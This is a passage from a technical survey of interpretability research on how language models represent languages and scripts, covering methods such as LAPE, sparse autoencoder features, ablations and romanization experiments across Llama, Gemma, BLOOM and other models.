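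The two methods measure different things, which may explain why that last finding seems to conflict with the weaker probe in BLOOM's first layer. Riemenschneider and Frank's probe predicted the language from a single position, which may hold an ambiguous token or a name. Zeng and colleagues averaged each neuron over a whole verse, so a neuron that responds to a few common French tokens could qualify even if it is inactive on most of the text.

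Their criterion is also loose. In the finished model, the key neurons of nine languages add up to 42% of all neurons. Silencing the French ones, 2.9% of the total, raised the model's perplexity (2 to the power of the loss in bits) by 20% on French and by at most 2% on other languages. Silencing the Arabic ones raised it by 309% on Arabic, but also by 47% to 109% on the other languages, so many of those neurons matter considerably for other languages too. These ablations were on the finished model, and the larger sets at early checkpoints may have included many neurons that the model hardly used, as in Pythia.

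The closest anyone has come to tracking use as well as presence is a study of grammar. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints at once. This makes it possible to follow a feature through training. They applied it to the middle layer of a BLOOM model with about a billion parameters, after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would hurt the model's choice between correct and incorrect verb forms, and then computed how this effect was divided among the checkpoints:

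share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effects| at all three checkpoints)

A feature for the main verb in English sentences had 78% of its effect at the first checkpoint and 7% at the last. A feature for relative pronouns, such as "que" and "that", was active in five languages and had about a third of its effect at each checkpoint. Shared features generally replaced those for a single language, though not steadily. The overlap between the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose clearly by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of those that Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation and brackets.

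A feature for English verbs could fade while the model's overall signal for English grows stronger, so these results do not show when a unit like L3N669 forms. They suggest that many language-selective units found early in training handle one language's version of a common task, and that these units become less necessary later.

In models trained on far more text, when languages separate depends on the method used to measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares two ways of assigning a language to activations in OLMo-2-7B, a mainly English model, and Apertus-8B, a more multilingual one. The first method fits a cluster to each language's activations and finds which cluster a new activation most resembles. The second decodes a short continuation from an intermediate layer and identifies the language of that text.

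In OLMo, the cluster method's confidence was high from the earliest checkpoint, after about 210 billion tokens, while the decoding method's confidence rose over the first 20% to 30% of training. In Apertus, the results of both methods changed sharply between 20% and 40%. The two models differ in data and design, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. The two methods also rarely assigned the same language to the same activations, at any stage of training. OLMo's earliest checkpoint comes late, since 210 billion tokens is nearly three quarters of Pythia's entire training. Pythia 70M had gained and lost most of its German neurons well before that point.

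## Finding language-selective units in larger models

Quirke and colleagues compared only two languages, in a model small enough to check neuron by neuron. Llama 2 70B has about 2.29 million neurons, and a researcher may want to compare twenty languages at once. Many searches on this scale use a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. Researchers need only a record of how often each neuron is active in each language to calculate it, so they don't have to train probes.

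### A score for selectivity

Tang and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through several models, using 100 million tokens per language. The languages were English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, though they left out Japanese for BLOOM, whose training data did not include it. For each neuron and each language k, they computed an activation rate pₖ, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates gives shares that add up to one:

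qₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

The LAPE score is the entropy of these shares:

LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

The score is zero if the neuron is active in only one language. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of languages, which it reaches when the neuron is active at the same rate in every language.

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of French tokens, 2% of German tokens and 2% of Chinese tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.44, gives shares of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the entropy of these shares is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of languages, which is about 1.4 for the first neuron and 3 for the second.

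The score doesn't depend on how large the rates are, because the division removes their scale. Rates a hundred times smaller, of 0.4%, 0.02% and 0.02%, give the same score of 0.37. But a neuron with these rates is active on only one in 250 French tokens, so it may only detect a name that happens to be common in the French sample. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a neuron's activation rate in at least one language to reach the 95th percentile of all the rates in the model, which was 51.5% for Llama 2 70B. The neuron with a rate of 40% on French would fail this test. From the neurons that passed, they kept those with the lowest scores, about 23,000, or 1% of the model's neurons.

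Both cut-offs are arbitrary, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* warns that the results depend heavily on them. A neuron that is active only on French articles and prepositions might be perfectly selective and still fall short of the minimum rate. The score also depends on which languages the researchers include. If French is the only Romance language in the set, a neuron that responds to all Romance languages will look selective for French.

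Of the 23,000 neurons, Tang and colleagues assigned about 5,000 to 6,200 to each language except English, which had 836. They suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data. A neuron can be assigned to more than one language, and the average is about 1.5 languages per neuron.

To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers set one language's neurons to zero, had the model answer questions, and asked GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 10. Without the French neurons, the average grade for French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50, while removing random neurons left it at 4.22. But removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade almost as much, to 2.57. Chinese was more separate, with its grade falling from 4.30 to 2.46 without the Chinese neurons but only to 3.21 without the Japanese neurons, about a quarter of which were also Chinese neurons.

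### Which layers, and which languages share

In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the second layer contained about 7,000 of the selected neurons. Layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues think that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation, and that the late layers convert the result back into the words of one language. Their finding that translations of the same text had the most similar activations in the layers between these two groups supports this interpretation.

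In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a model built for 23 languages. In Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, most of the language-selective neurons were in layers 17 to 28, peaking at layers 27 and 28. The early layers had only small peaks, around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. The other models showed a similar pattern.

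The two studies used different models, languages and texts. Any of these could explain the disagreement, but the model seems the most likely cause. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) ran LAPE on Llama 3.2 1B with 15 languages and different texts, and also found the neurons mainly in the middle and late layers. Vocabulary size is one possible reason. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and the Llama 3 models have 128,000, so Llama 2 splits foreign words into more fragments, which its early layers may have to reassemble. The cause is still unclear, though, because BLOOM has an even larger vocabulary and Zeng and colleagues found its key neurons concentrated in the first layers.

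The studies' results are more consistent on which languages share neurons. In Llama 3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250, or 77% of the Dutch neurons and 59% of the Afrikaans ones. Languages with non-Latin scripts tend to have more neurons (1,492 for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese) and share few of them with Latin-script languages.

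Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems require dedicated neurons. LAPE may also raise the number of Tibetan neurons because it keeps the neurons with the lowest scores. A neuron active only on Tibetan scores zero, while one equally active on Swedish, Danish and Norwegian scores at least 1.10. At least six of the 21 languages are Germanic, but Tibetan has no close relative among them. Researchers could test this explanation by adding Dzongkha, a related language in the same script, and seeing whether the number of Tibetan neurons falls.

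LAPE also can't distinguish a neuron that detects Tibetan from one that detects the Tibetan script, though rewriting the text in Latin letters can help separate the two. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses LAPE to study this problem.

### Searching the features of sparse autoencoders

Since many neurons respond to more than one thing, Andrylie and colleagues adapted LAPE to the features of sparse autoencoders, calling the new method SAE-LAPE. They used EleutherAI's autoencoders, trained on the feed-forward outputs of Llama 3.2 1B. These have 131,072 features in each of 16 layers.

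These autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each token in each layer, so the average feature is active on about 0.02% of tokens. The 95th percentile of the rates is only 0.07%, and using it as the minimum rate would exclude almost nothing. Andrylie and colleagues therefore required that, in at least one language, a feature be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the text examples. They then counted it as specific to a language if its rate in every other language was less than half as high.

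Only 540 features passed, and another 503 were shared between languages. Features specific to one language and those shared by two to eight languages were mainly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers.

The number of features per language partly reflects the autoencoder's training data, which was 74% English and the rest German, French, Spanish and Italian. All five had fewer language-specific features than the other ten languages. An autoencoder trained on a lot of English may learn many narrow English features, none of them active often enough to pass the filters.

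The 540 features amount to about two per language in each layer. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar number by another method in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used autoencoders for the residual stream of Gemma 2 (a model family from Google) and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran translations of the same 100 sentences through each model in ten languages. They scored each feature by how strongly it was active:

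ν = (mean activation on the language) − (average of its mean activations on the other languages)

This score is nearly the same as the one Gurnee and colleagues used to rank neurons. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest, and for some, a second feature also scored high.

The score ν accounts for how strongly a feature activates, which LAPE ignores, but it can rank a feature shared between languages above one exclusive to a single language. Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 60 on French, 50 on Spanish and zero on the other eight languages. Its score for French is 60 minus 50/9, its mean over the other nine languages, or about 54. A feature active only on French, with a mean of 40, scores 40. Deng and colleagues found that in several layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

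### What these features respond to

Language features respond to the surrounding text as well as to the word itself, like the Go neuron that is active on "return" only in Go code. Deng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write short sentences that ended in a noun, then replacing the noun with its translation in another language. When a French or Korean noun ended a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature was more active on the noun than when the noun stood alone, though less active than on a Spanish noun. The feature for the noun's own language became less active. Both changes were larger in later layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

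They also removed features from the residual stream x by subtracting its component along the feature's direction d, scaled to length one:

x′ = x − (d · x) d

This removes everything along d, including what other features contribute, so it is a stronger intervention than setting the feature to zero. Removing a language's top two features raised the model's loss on that language much more than on other languages.

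In some layers, removing both French features damaged French more than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The damage to Spanish and Japanese was roughly the sum of the separate effects. The larger effect on French would be expected if the two features carry partly the same information, since either can compensate when the other is missing. This supports redundancy as one reason removing a single unit from a larger model often has little effect.

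Determining exactly what a feature represents is harder, because the examples that activate it most strongly can mislead, as they could with the Pythia neuron and its German fragment. Andrylie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each feature from its 40 strongest examples, and it labeled one of the Thai features "Thailand". But every feature in their set is active in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and most Thai sentences do not mention Thailand, so the label must describe only the feature's strongest activations. A feature they classed as Turkish was most active on verb endings in Romance languages, and one they classed as Japanese responded strongly to pieces of Bulgarian words.

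### Do the features beat simpler methods?

Andrylie and colleagues built a language classifier from their features. For each language, they counted how often its features were active across all the tokens in a text and all the model's layers, then chose the language with the highest count. On texts in 15 languages, the classifier for Llama 3.2 1B was slightly less accurate than fastText, a small and widely used text classifier. A version that used neurons chosen by LAPE did poorly. With Gemma 2, both versions came close to fastText overall but were weaker on some languages. The method is biased towards languages with more features, which causes errors on mixed texts.

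This accuracy is good evidence that the features track language, but weaker evidence that a sparse autoencoder is the best way to identify the input's language from a model's activations, because Andrylie and colleagues did not compare their classifier with an ordinary linear probe on the same activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for other properties in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained probes to answer 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Some probes used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and others used the features of its sparse autoencoders. For each question, they chose the best method on validation data and tested it on new data. Adding the autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered the average result. The autoencoder probes also did not help when training examples were few or unbalanced,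 or when some labels were wrong.

The autoencoder probes also often did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when the test texts differed from the training texts. Three of the eight tests of this kind changed the language of the text. For example, one probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then tested on altered ones.

None of the 113 tasks was language identification, where sparse autoencoders might do better because language affects almost every token. Neurons may also be useful, despite the assumption that each one responds to too many different things. In a test of verb forms, Arora and colleagues found that neurons explained the model's choice about as compactly as autoencoder features did, provided they measured the neurons inside the feed-forward layer rather than at its output. A probe is a simpler way to identify a text's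 language, but a feature is more useful for seeing which words the model responds to or for removing one part of the signal.

### Signals below zero and shared neurons

LAPE counts a neuron as active when its value is above zero. This suits older networks, in which the nonlinear function turned all negative values into zero. Llama models use the SiLU function, whose output can fall to about −0.28, and these negative values affect what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Suppose a neuron is usually near −0.25 on English and near −0.05 on every other language. It distinguishes English well, but LAPE discards it because its activation rate is close to zero in every language.

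*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the whole range of a neuron's values in each pair of languages:

overlap(k, m) = ∫ min(fₖ(v), fₘ(v)) dv

Here fₖ(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups to minimize the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. If that overlap is below a threshold, the method keeps the neuron and assigns it to the languages in the smaller group.

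The grouping also helps identify neurons shared between languages. A neuron that is equally active in Chinese and Japanese has a LAPE score of at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so it ranks behind every neuron that is nearly exclusive to one language. The new method can keep it and label it as belonging to both.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B in the same seven languages that Tang and colleagues used. They replaced the selected neurons' values with their averages on the other languages, much as Quirke and colleagues had fixed L3N669 at its English average. On Wikipedia text, replacing the neurons chosen by the new method raised the loss on their own language 4.9 times as much per neuron, on average, as replacing those chosen by LAPE.

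The difference was greatest for English. Replacing the neurons that LAPE assigned to English had no measurable effect, but replacing those the new method found raised the loss on English by 1.47 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than three quarters. The small number of English neurons that Tang and colleagues found may therefore be due more to LAPE than to how models handle English.

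The model's loss on Chinese depended much more on neurons shared with Japanese than on neurons assigned to Chinese alone. Replacing the neurons that the new method assigned to Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01 nats. Replacing 232 neurons that it assigned to both languages raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The two languages share many characters, so these neurons may detect the characters rather than either language.

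Part of the improvement over LAPE may come from a simpler change: giving a better score to neurons with a high activation rate in at least one language. The researchers tested a variant of LAPE that does this. They measured selectivity as the damage to the intended languages divided by the damage to the others, using equal numbers of neurons for each method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method was four to eight times as selective as LAPE, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times as selective as the variant. On SmolLM3 3B, a smaller model, it was 2.6 to 3.5 times as selective as the variant.

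### Selective neurons that the model may not need

A neuron can be active only on Vietnamese without contributing much to how well the model handles Vietnamese. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) propose a stricter standard, under which a group of neurons is specific to a language only if removing the group harms the model's performance in that language more than in others.

Testing every possible group is impossible, so CRANE first narrows the candidates. It starts from the model's output score and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the neurons that contributed to it. This gives each neuron a relevance value for each text. CRANE then looks for neurons whose relevance in one language is concentrated in a few extreme values, using a statistic called kurtosis:

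kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

R is the neuron's relevance, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R. The fourth power gives extreme values a very large weight. Le and Li set the candidates to zero and measure the damage only after this selection, so the intervention is a check on neurons already chosen.

They tested Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, removing the same number of neurons with each method. The figures are the percentage of correct answers:

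| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, same number as for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Chinese, chosen by LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, chosen by CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

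Removing the LAPE neurons made almost no difference, which supports the criticism. The neurons CRANE identified for Vietnamese mattered more, but they were not very specific to that language. Removing them lowered scores by 15 percentage points in Vietnamese and 11 in English. Removing CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered scores less than removing random ones, and the drop was larger in Vietnamese than in Chinese. The model was also weak to begin with. Its Chinese and Vietnamese scores could not fall far because they were already close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

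These results seem to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that removing LAPE neurons clearly harmed performance in the target language, including in this 7-billion-parameter model. But they tested this model by measuring how well it predicted ordinary text. A model can get worse at predicting the next Vietnamese word and still choose the right answer from four options, because choosing requires understanding the text but not writing any.

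When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features of one language, the loss rose mainly on that language. They also tested the model on choosing which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. Suppressing the Japanese features lowered accuracy in English from 81% to 52%, close to chance, while suppressing the French features did not change accuracy in French. When they suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13, accuracy hardly changed in most cases. An intervention can therefore look specific to one language on one measure but harm performance in other languages on another. A convincing test would need both measures, as well as a comparison with suppressing the same number of randomly chosen features.

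### Hundreds of detectors, none in control

Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. For each of the 54 prompts, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the model's most likely next tokens. They measured how well these contributions identified the prompt's language using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt in a given language ranks above a randomly chosen prompt in another language. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

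Hundreds of neurons identified a language well, and many had an AUROC of 1. They occurred throughout the model but were most common in the final layers, which agrees with what Gurgurov and colleagues found in the base version of the model.

A neuron can get a perfect score on 54 similar prompts by detecting a word that all the prompts in one language share. One of the perfect German neurons is in the very first layer and, according to its automatic description, responds to the fragment "Ant". The English prompts end with "Answer:", so the German ones probably end with "Antwort:", and any neuron that detects this word would separate German from the other languages perfectly. Another perfect neuron in the first layer responds to "Answer", and neither neuron would reliably detect a language in ordinary text.

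Other neurons seem more involved in producing words in a particular language. The largest contribution came from an Arabic neuron in the last layer, which supplied about 9% of the total score on Arabic prompts and almost nothing on the others. The largest German contribution was under 5%. Arora and colleagues found no neuron that controls the output language by itself, so switching languages may require changing many neurons at once.

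Single neurons can have large effects on other tasks in this model. Arora and colleagues also asked it 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" By changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

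## Language or script

LAPE can't distinguish neurons that detect Hindi from neurons that detect Devanagari letters, because most collections of text contain very little Hindi in any other script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart by changing the script while keeping the language the same. They studied neurons and sparse autoencoder features in two sizes of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and two Llama models, Llama 3 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

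### Hindi in Latin letters

Verma and colleagues took 997 sentences with translations in eleven languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, and used a rule-based program to rewrite the non-Latin ones in Latin letters. This gave three versions of each Hindi sentence: one in Devanagari, one in Latin letters with diacritics (marks such as the line in "ā"), and one in Latin letters without them. The words and their order stayed the same. The researchers then ran the LAPE search separately on each version and compared the units it selected.

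They measured how far two sets of units agree by their Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the search selects 100 units for Devanagari Hindi and 100 for romanized Hindi, and 40 units are in both sets. Together the sets contain 160 different units, so the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25.

For languages with non-Latin scripts, the overlap between native and romanized units was mostly below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Even removing diacritics changed many of the units. The overlap between romanized units and English units was close to zero, so by this measure the models don't represent romanized Hindi as either Hindi or English.

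Some difference is inevitable in the first layers because the two versions of the text consist of different tokens. If later layers merged the versions into a common signal for Hindi, the overlap should rise steeply with depth. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between neurons rose only to about 0.3, around layer 9 of 16, and the overlap between autoencoder features stayed low throughout.

### Shuffled words

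Verma and colleagues next shuffled the words within each sentence, which kept the letters but destroyed the word order, and repeated the search. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and Russian, the overlap between the units found with the original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. Several Latin-script languages had a lower overlap between autoencoder features, perhaps because these languages share many word fragments, so a feature needs a longer sequence to distinguish them.

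Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a program that shuffles words by splitting sentences at spaces would leave their order almost unchanged. Korean and Russian use spaces, so they are safer evidence.

The result suggests that most of these units respond to which tokens are in the text and depend little on syntax, much like the sums over tokens that Gibson found in GPT-2's first layer. But shuffling leaves each word intact, including its case ending or verb form, so a unit could still respond to grammar within words. And because LAPE measures only how often a unit is active, it would count a unit as unchanged if shuffling altered which tokens activate it but not how often it is active.

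### Which units the models need

Verma and colleagues also tested whether the units carry information about a language's structure. They took properties from lang2vec, a database that describes languages by family, syntax and sound system, and fitted a separate line for each unit and property:

y = βx + ε

Here x is the unit's average activation on a language, y is the property, such as whether objects come before verbs, and ε is the error. Each line's score is R², the share of the variation between languages that it explains, measured on languages left out of the fit. In the autoencoder features of Llama 3.2 1B, language family was readable from the early layers, while properties of the sound system became readable mainly in the deepest ones. Units selected in both scripts generally predicted the properties best.

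These scores are weak evidence that the model represents linguistic structure. Related languages often share a script, so a unit that detects Cyrillic letters would also predict which languages are Slavic. The researchers also kept each unit's best score within each group of properties, and with few languages to compare, some units will score well by luck.

To find out which units matter for generation, they changed groups of neurons and measured the model's perplexity. For the shuffling test, they set the neurons to zero. For the romanization test, they replaced the neurons' activations on Hindi with their averages on English. The table gives the perplexity on Hindi divided by its normal value, so 1 means no change:

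| Hindi neurons changed | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with and without shuffling | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.11 |
| Selected only without shuffling | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Selected in both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Selected only in Devanagari | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

In the two Llama models, changing random groups of the same size moved perplexity by less than 6%. Gemma's results are harder to interpret because one random group raised its perplexity 2.6-fold. The model often switched to English, which it predicts more easily, so the fall to 0.31 is not an improvement.

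Verma and colleagues conclude that generation depends most on units that survive changes of surface form. For Hindi in the Llama models, their results support this for changes in word order but not in script. Without the neurons that survive shuffling, Llama 3.2 1B even put Latin letters inside Devanagari words. But the neurons selected only in Devanagari had a far larger effect than those that survive a change of script. In an appendix, Verma and colleagues give a reading that fits both results, which is that the models write Hindi using neurons that depend on the script but not on word order.

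Group size may also explain part of the pattern. If two searches select the same number of neurons and the overlap is 0.7, the shared neurons outnumber those found only in the original text by nearly five to one. At an overlap of 0.2, the neurons found only in the original text outnumber the shared ones by two to one. The larger group would then have had the larger effect in both Llama tests. Dividing each effect by the number of neurons changed would show whether the shared neurons matter more individually.

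### Could the test exaggerate the role of script?

Tokenization is a confound because Devanagari and Latin text have almost no tokens in common. Verma and colleagues reply that the overlap in units stays low well beyond the first layers. But tokenization can affect LAPE in any layer, because a unit's activation rate depends on how many tokens each word takes. For example, if a neuron is active on one token per Hindi word, and each word takes two tokens in Devanagari but four in Latin letters, the neuron's activation rate falls from 50% to 25%. It could then drop below the minimum rate, even though it still responds to every word.

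Romanized text is common in messages and on social media but is also scarce in training data. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, point out that large web collections discard text whose language a classifier cannot identify confidently. On a benchmark of Indian languages, the best earlier classifiers were nearly 99% accurate on native scripts but only about 80% on romanized text. The web collection MADLAD-400 has romanized text for only seven of the twenty South Asian languages they studied.

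There is also no standard spelling. Benton and colleagues list "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" and "sumpoorn" as ways people write one word for "complete". A rule-based program would always write something like "sampūrṇa", which a model has probably seen less often than the informal spellings.

Verma and colleagues checked whether the models understand the romanized sentences by having them translate the sentences into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference translation. Llama 3 8B scored 0.75 on Russian in Cyrillic and 0.67 on romanized Russian, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the low overlap in Russian. But romanization lowered its score from 0.72 to 0.42 on Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 on Japanese. For these languages, the low overlap may partly reflect the model's poor understanding of the romanized text.

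Models also perform worse on informal spellings. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on real health queries in five Indian languages and Nepali. The models scored up to 24 points lower on romanized messages.

The selection method also favours surface cues, since distinctive letters are an easy way to separate one language from the others. Verma and colleagues romanized all the non-Latin languages before repeating the search, so the languages Hindi was compared with changed too. Hindi and Urdu look nothing alike in their native scripts but are easy to confuse in Latin letters, and all four spellings of "complete" occur in both. A neuron could be equally active on Hindi in either script and still be selected only in the first search, because it is also active on romanized Urdu.

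Probes can identify a language from a model's activations even when the model has no units selective for that language. Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026), in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, ran eight languages through ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian text. LAPE assigned no selective units to English, French, German or Turkish and the most to Japanese, yet probes could partly identify all eight languages. Basirat and colleagues suggest that Japanese has the most selective units because its writing shares so few word fragments with Persian.

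So the romanization test is good evidence that the units LAPE selects depend on the form of the text, but much weaker evidence that the models lack a representation of Hindi common to both scripts.

### The same meaning in two scripts

Serbian allows a cleaner comparison, because converting it between Latin and Cyrillic changes only the letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the autoencoder features active at the end of each sentence in five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, versus 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Paraphrasing a sentence within one script gave an overlap of about 0.54, so it altered the features slightly more than changing the script did.

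Karne used only 30 sets of sentences. The last token may often be a full stop, which is the same in both scripts, but unrelated sentences would share it too, so it can't explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.28. The gap also widened with model size, and in the largest model the overlap was 0.65 for identical sentences and about 0.21 for unrelated ones.

Karne and Verma and colleagues can both be right, because Karne compared all active features, while Verma and colleagues compared only language-selective units. Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 100 features in each script, and 73 are the same. The overlap is 73 shared features out of 127 distinct ones, or about 0.57, which is close to Karne's average. Each script still has 27 features of its own, and a search that picks selective units only from these will find no overlap. The two scripts can therefore share most of what the model represents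 about the sentence without sharing the units that best identify the language.

Patching experiments support the idea of shared meaning. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 9B translate words such as "elephant" from Hindi into Italian. They copied the activations from the end of the word into a run that was translating a different word from Malayalam into Italian, and measured how likely the model became to write the Italian for "elephant". The results were nearly identical whether the Hindi was in Devanagari or Latin letters, whichever layer the copying started from. The words were simple, so this does not show that the model understands a long romanized message as well as one in Devanagari.

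Latin letters also appear in the models' intermediate layers when the output is in another script. Saji and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which token would be most likely at that point. When Llama 2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, fragments of the romanized form, "darwaza", appeared between layers 20 and 29, before the Devanagari letters. They found such romanized forms for six of the seven languages they measured, all except Chinese.

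These romanized forms appear only intermittently. In Gemma 2 9B, a romanized token rarely reached a probability of 10% when the model was producing the first token of a word, but it did so in up to about 20% of cases at the last token, depending on the layer and language. Some matches may be accidental, since the count includes short pieces of the romanized word. The logit lens also shows only what the output step can decode from a layer, so the model may not need the romanized form to produce the Devanagari one.

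Models can also change script while largely keeping the content. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Hindi prompts in Latin script. They replaced the outputs of five late attention heads, out of about a thousand, with the same heads' outputs on the Devanagari versions of the prompts. When they did this at every step, the model answered all 70 test prompts in Devanagari. Replacing the outputs of five random heads never switched the script. Heads chosen using Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages tested, which included Russian and Greek, so they seem to control script more generally than a Hindi neuron would.

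Gurgurov and colleagues also report that probes could barely distinguish the two scripts in this model's early layers. This is surprising because the scripts' tokens already differ at the input, and it may reflect a weakness of the probes. In Aya Expanse 8B, the same kind of probe worked well in most layers.

### Different languages in the same letters

Letters alone cannot explain how models separate languages that share a script. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that LAPE neurons overlap especially strongly between Indonesian and Malay, which are closely related, and to some extent between French and Haitian Creole. If these neurons detected only the script, all Latin-script languages would share roughly the same ones. But related languages share words and spellings as well as grammar, so the neurons may still respond to the surface form of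 words.

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on Spanish and Portuguese translations of the same parliamentary sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence and computed a centre for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, about 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's centre.

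They also trained linear probes on sentences in about 200 languages, and the average F1 was between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer. Thai, the only language in the set that uses the Thai script, scored almost 1.00, while Hindi scored about 0.76 because the probes confused it with other languages written in Devanagari. A distinctive script makes a language easy to identify, but Spanish and Portuguese still scored about 0.95 even though many other languages in the set use the Latin script.

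The most direct test keeps the words fixed and changes the language around them. "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week") is correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. Martins and Dunn collected 70 such sentences, put a clearly Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence in front of each, and averaged the activations over the ambiguous sentence alone. The averages shifted with the language of the preceding sentence, most of all when it was French.

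Martins and Dunn also conclude that the model leans towards Spanish when there is no context, but their counts give this little support. In layer 8, 77% of the ambiguous sentences were closest to the Portuguese centre. In the last layer, about two thirds were closest to the French centre, but so were 97% of the sentences with a clearly Portuguese opening. This suggests that the centres from parliamentary text are a bad guide in that layer.

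Deng and colleagues found a similar effect of context when they put foreign nouns into Spanish sentences. The activations depended on the surrounding language as well as on the word. Neither experiment measured the neurons that LAPE selects. Recording those neurons on the 70 ambiguous sentences would show whether a "Spanish neuron" responds to the context or only to Spanish spellings.

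## Genre, register and style

There is much less evidence on genre and style than on language, and most of it shows only that information about them is present in a model's activations. The main obstacle is that genre and topic are usually correlated, so an experiment on genre can easily measure topic instead.

### Reading genre from activations

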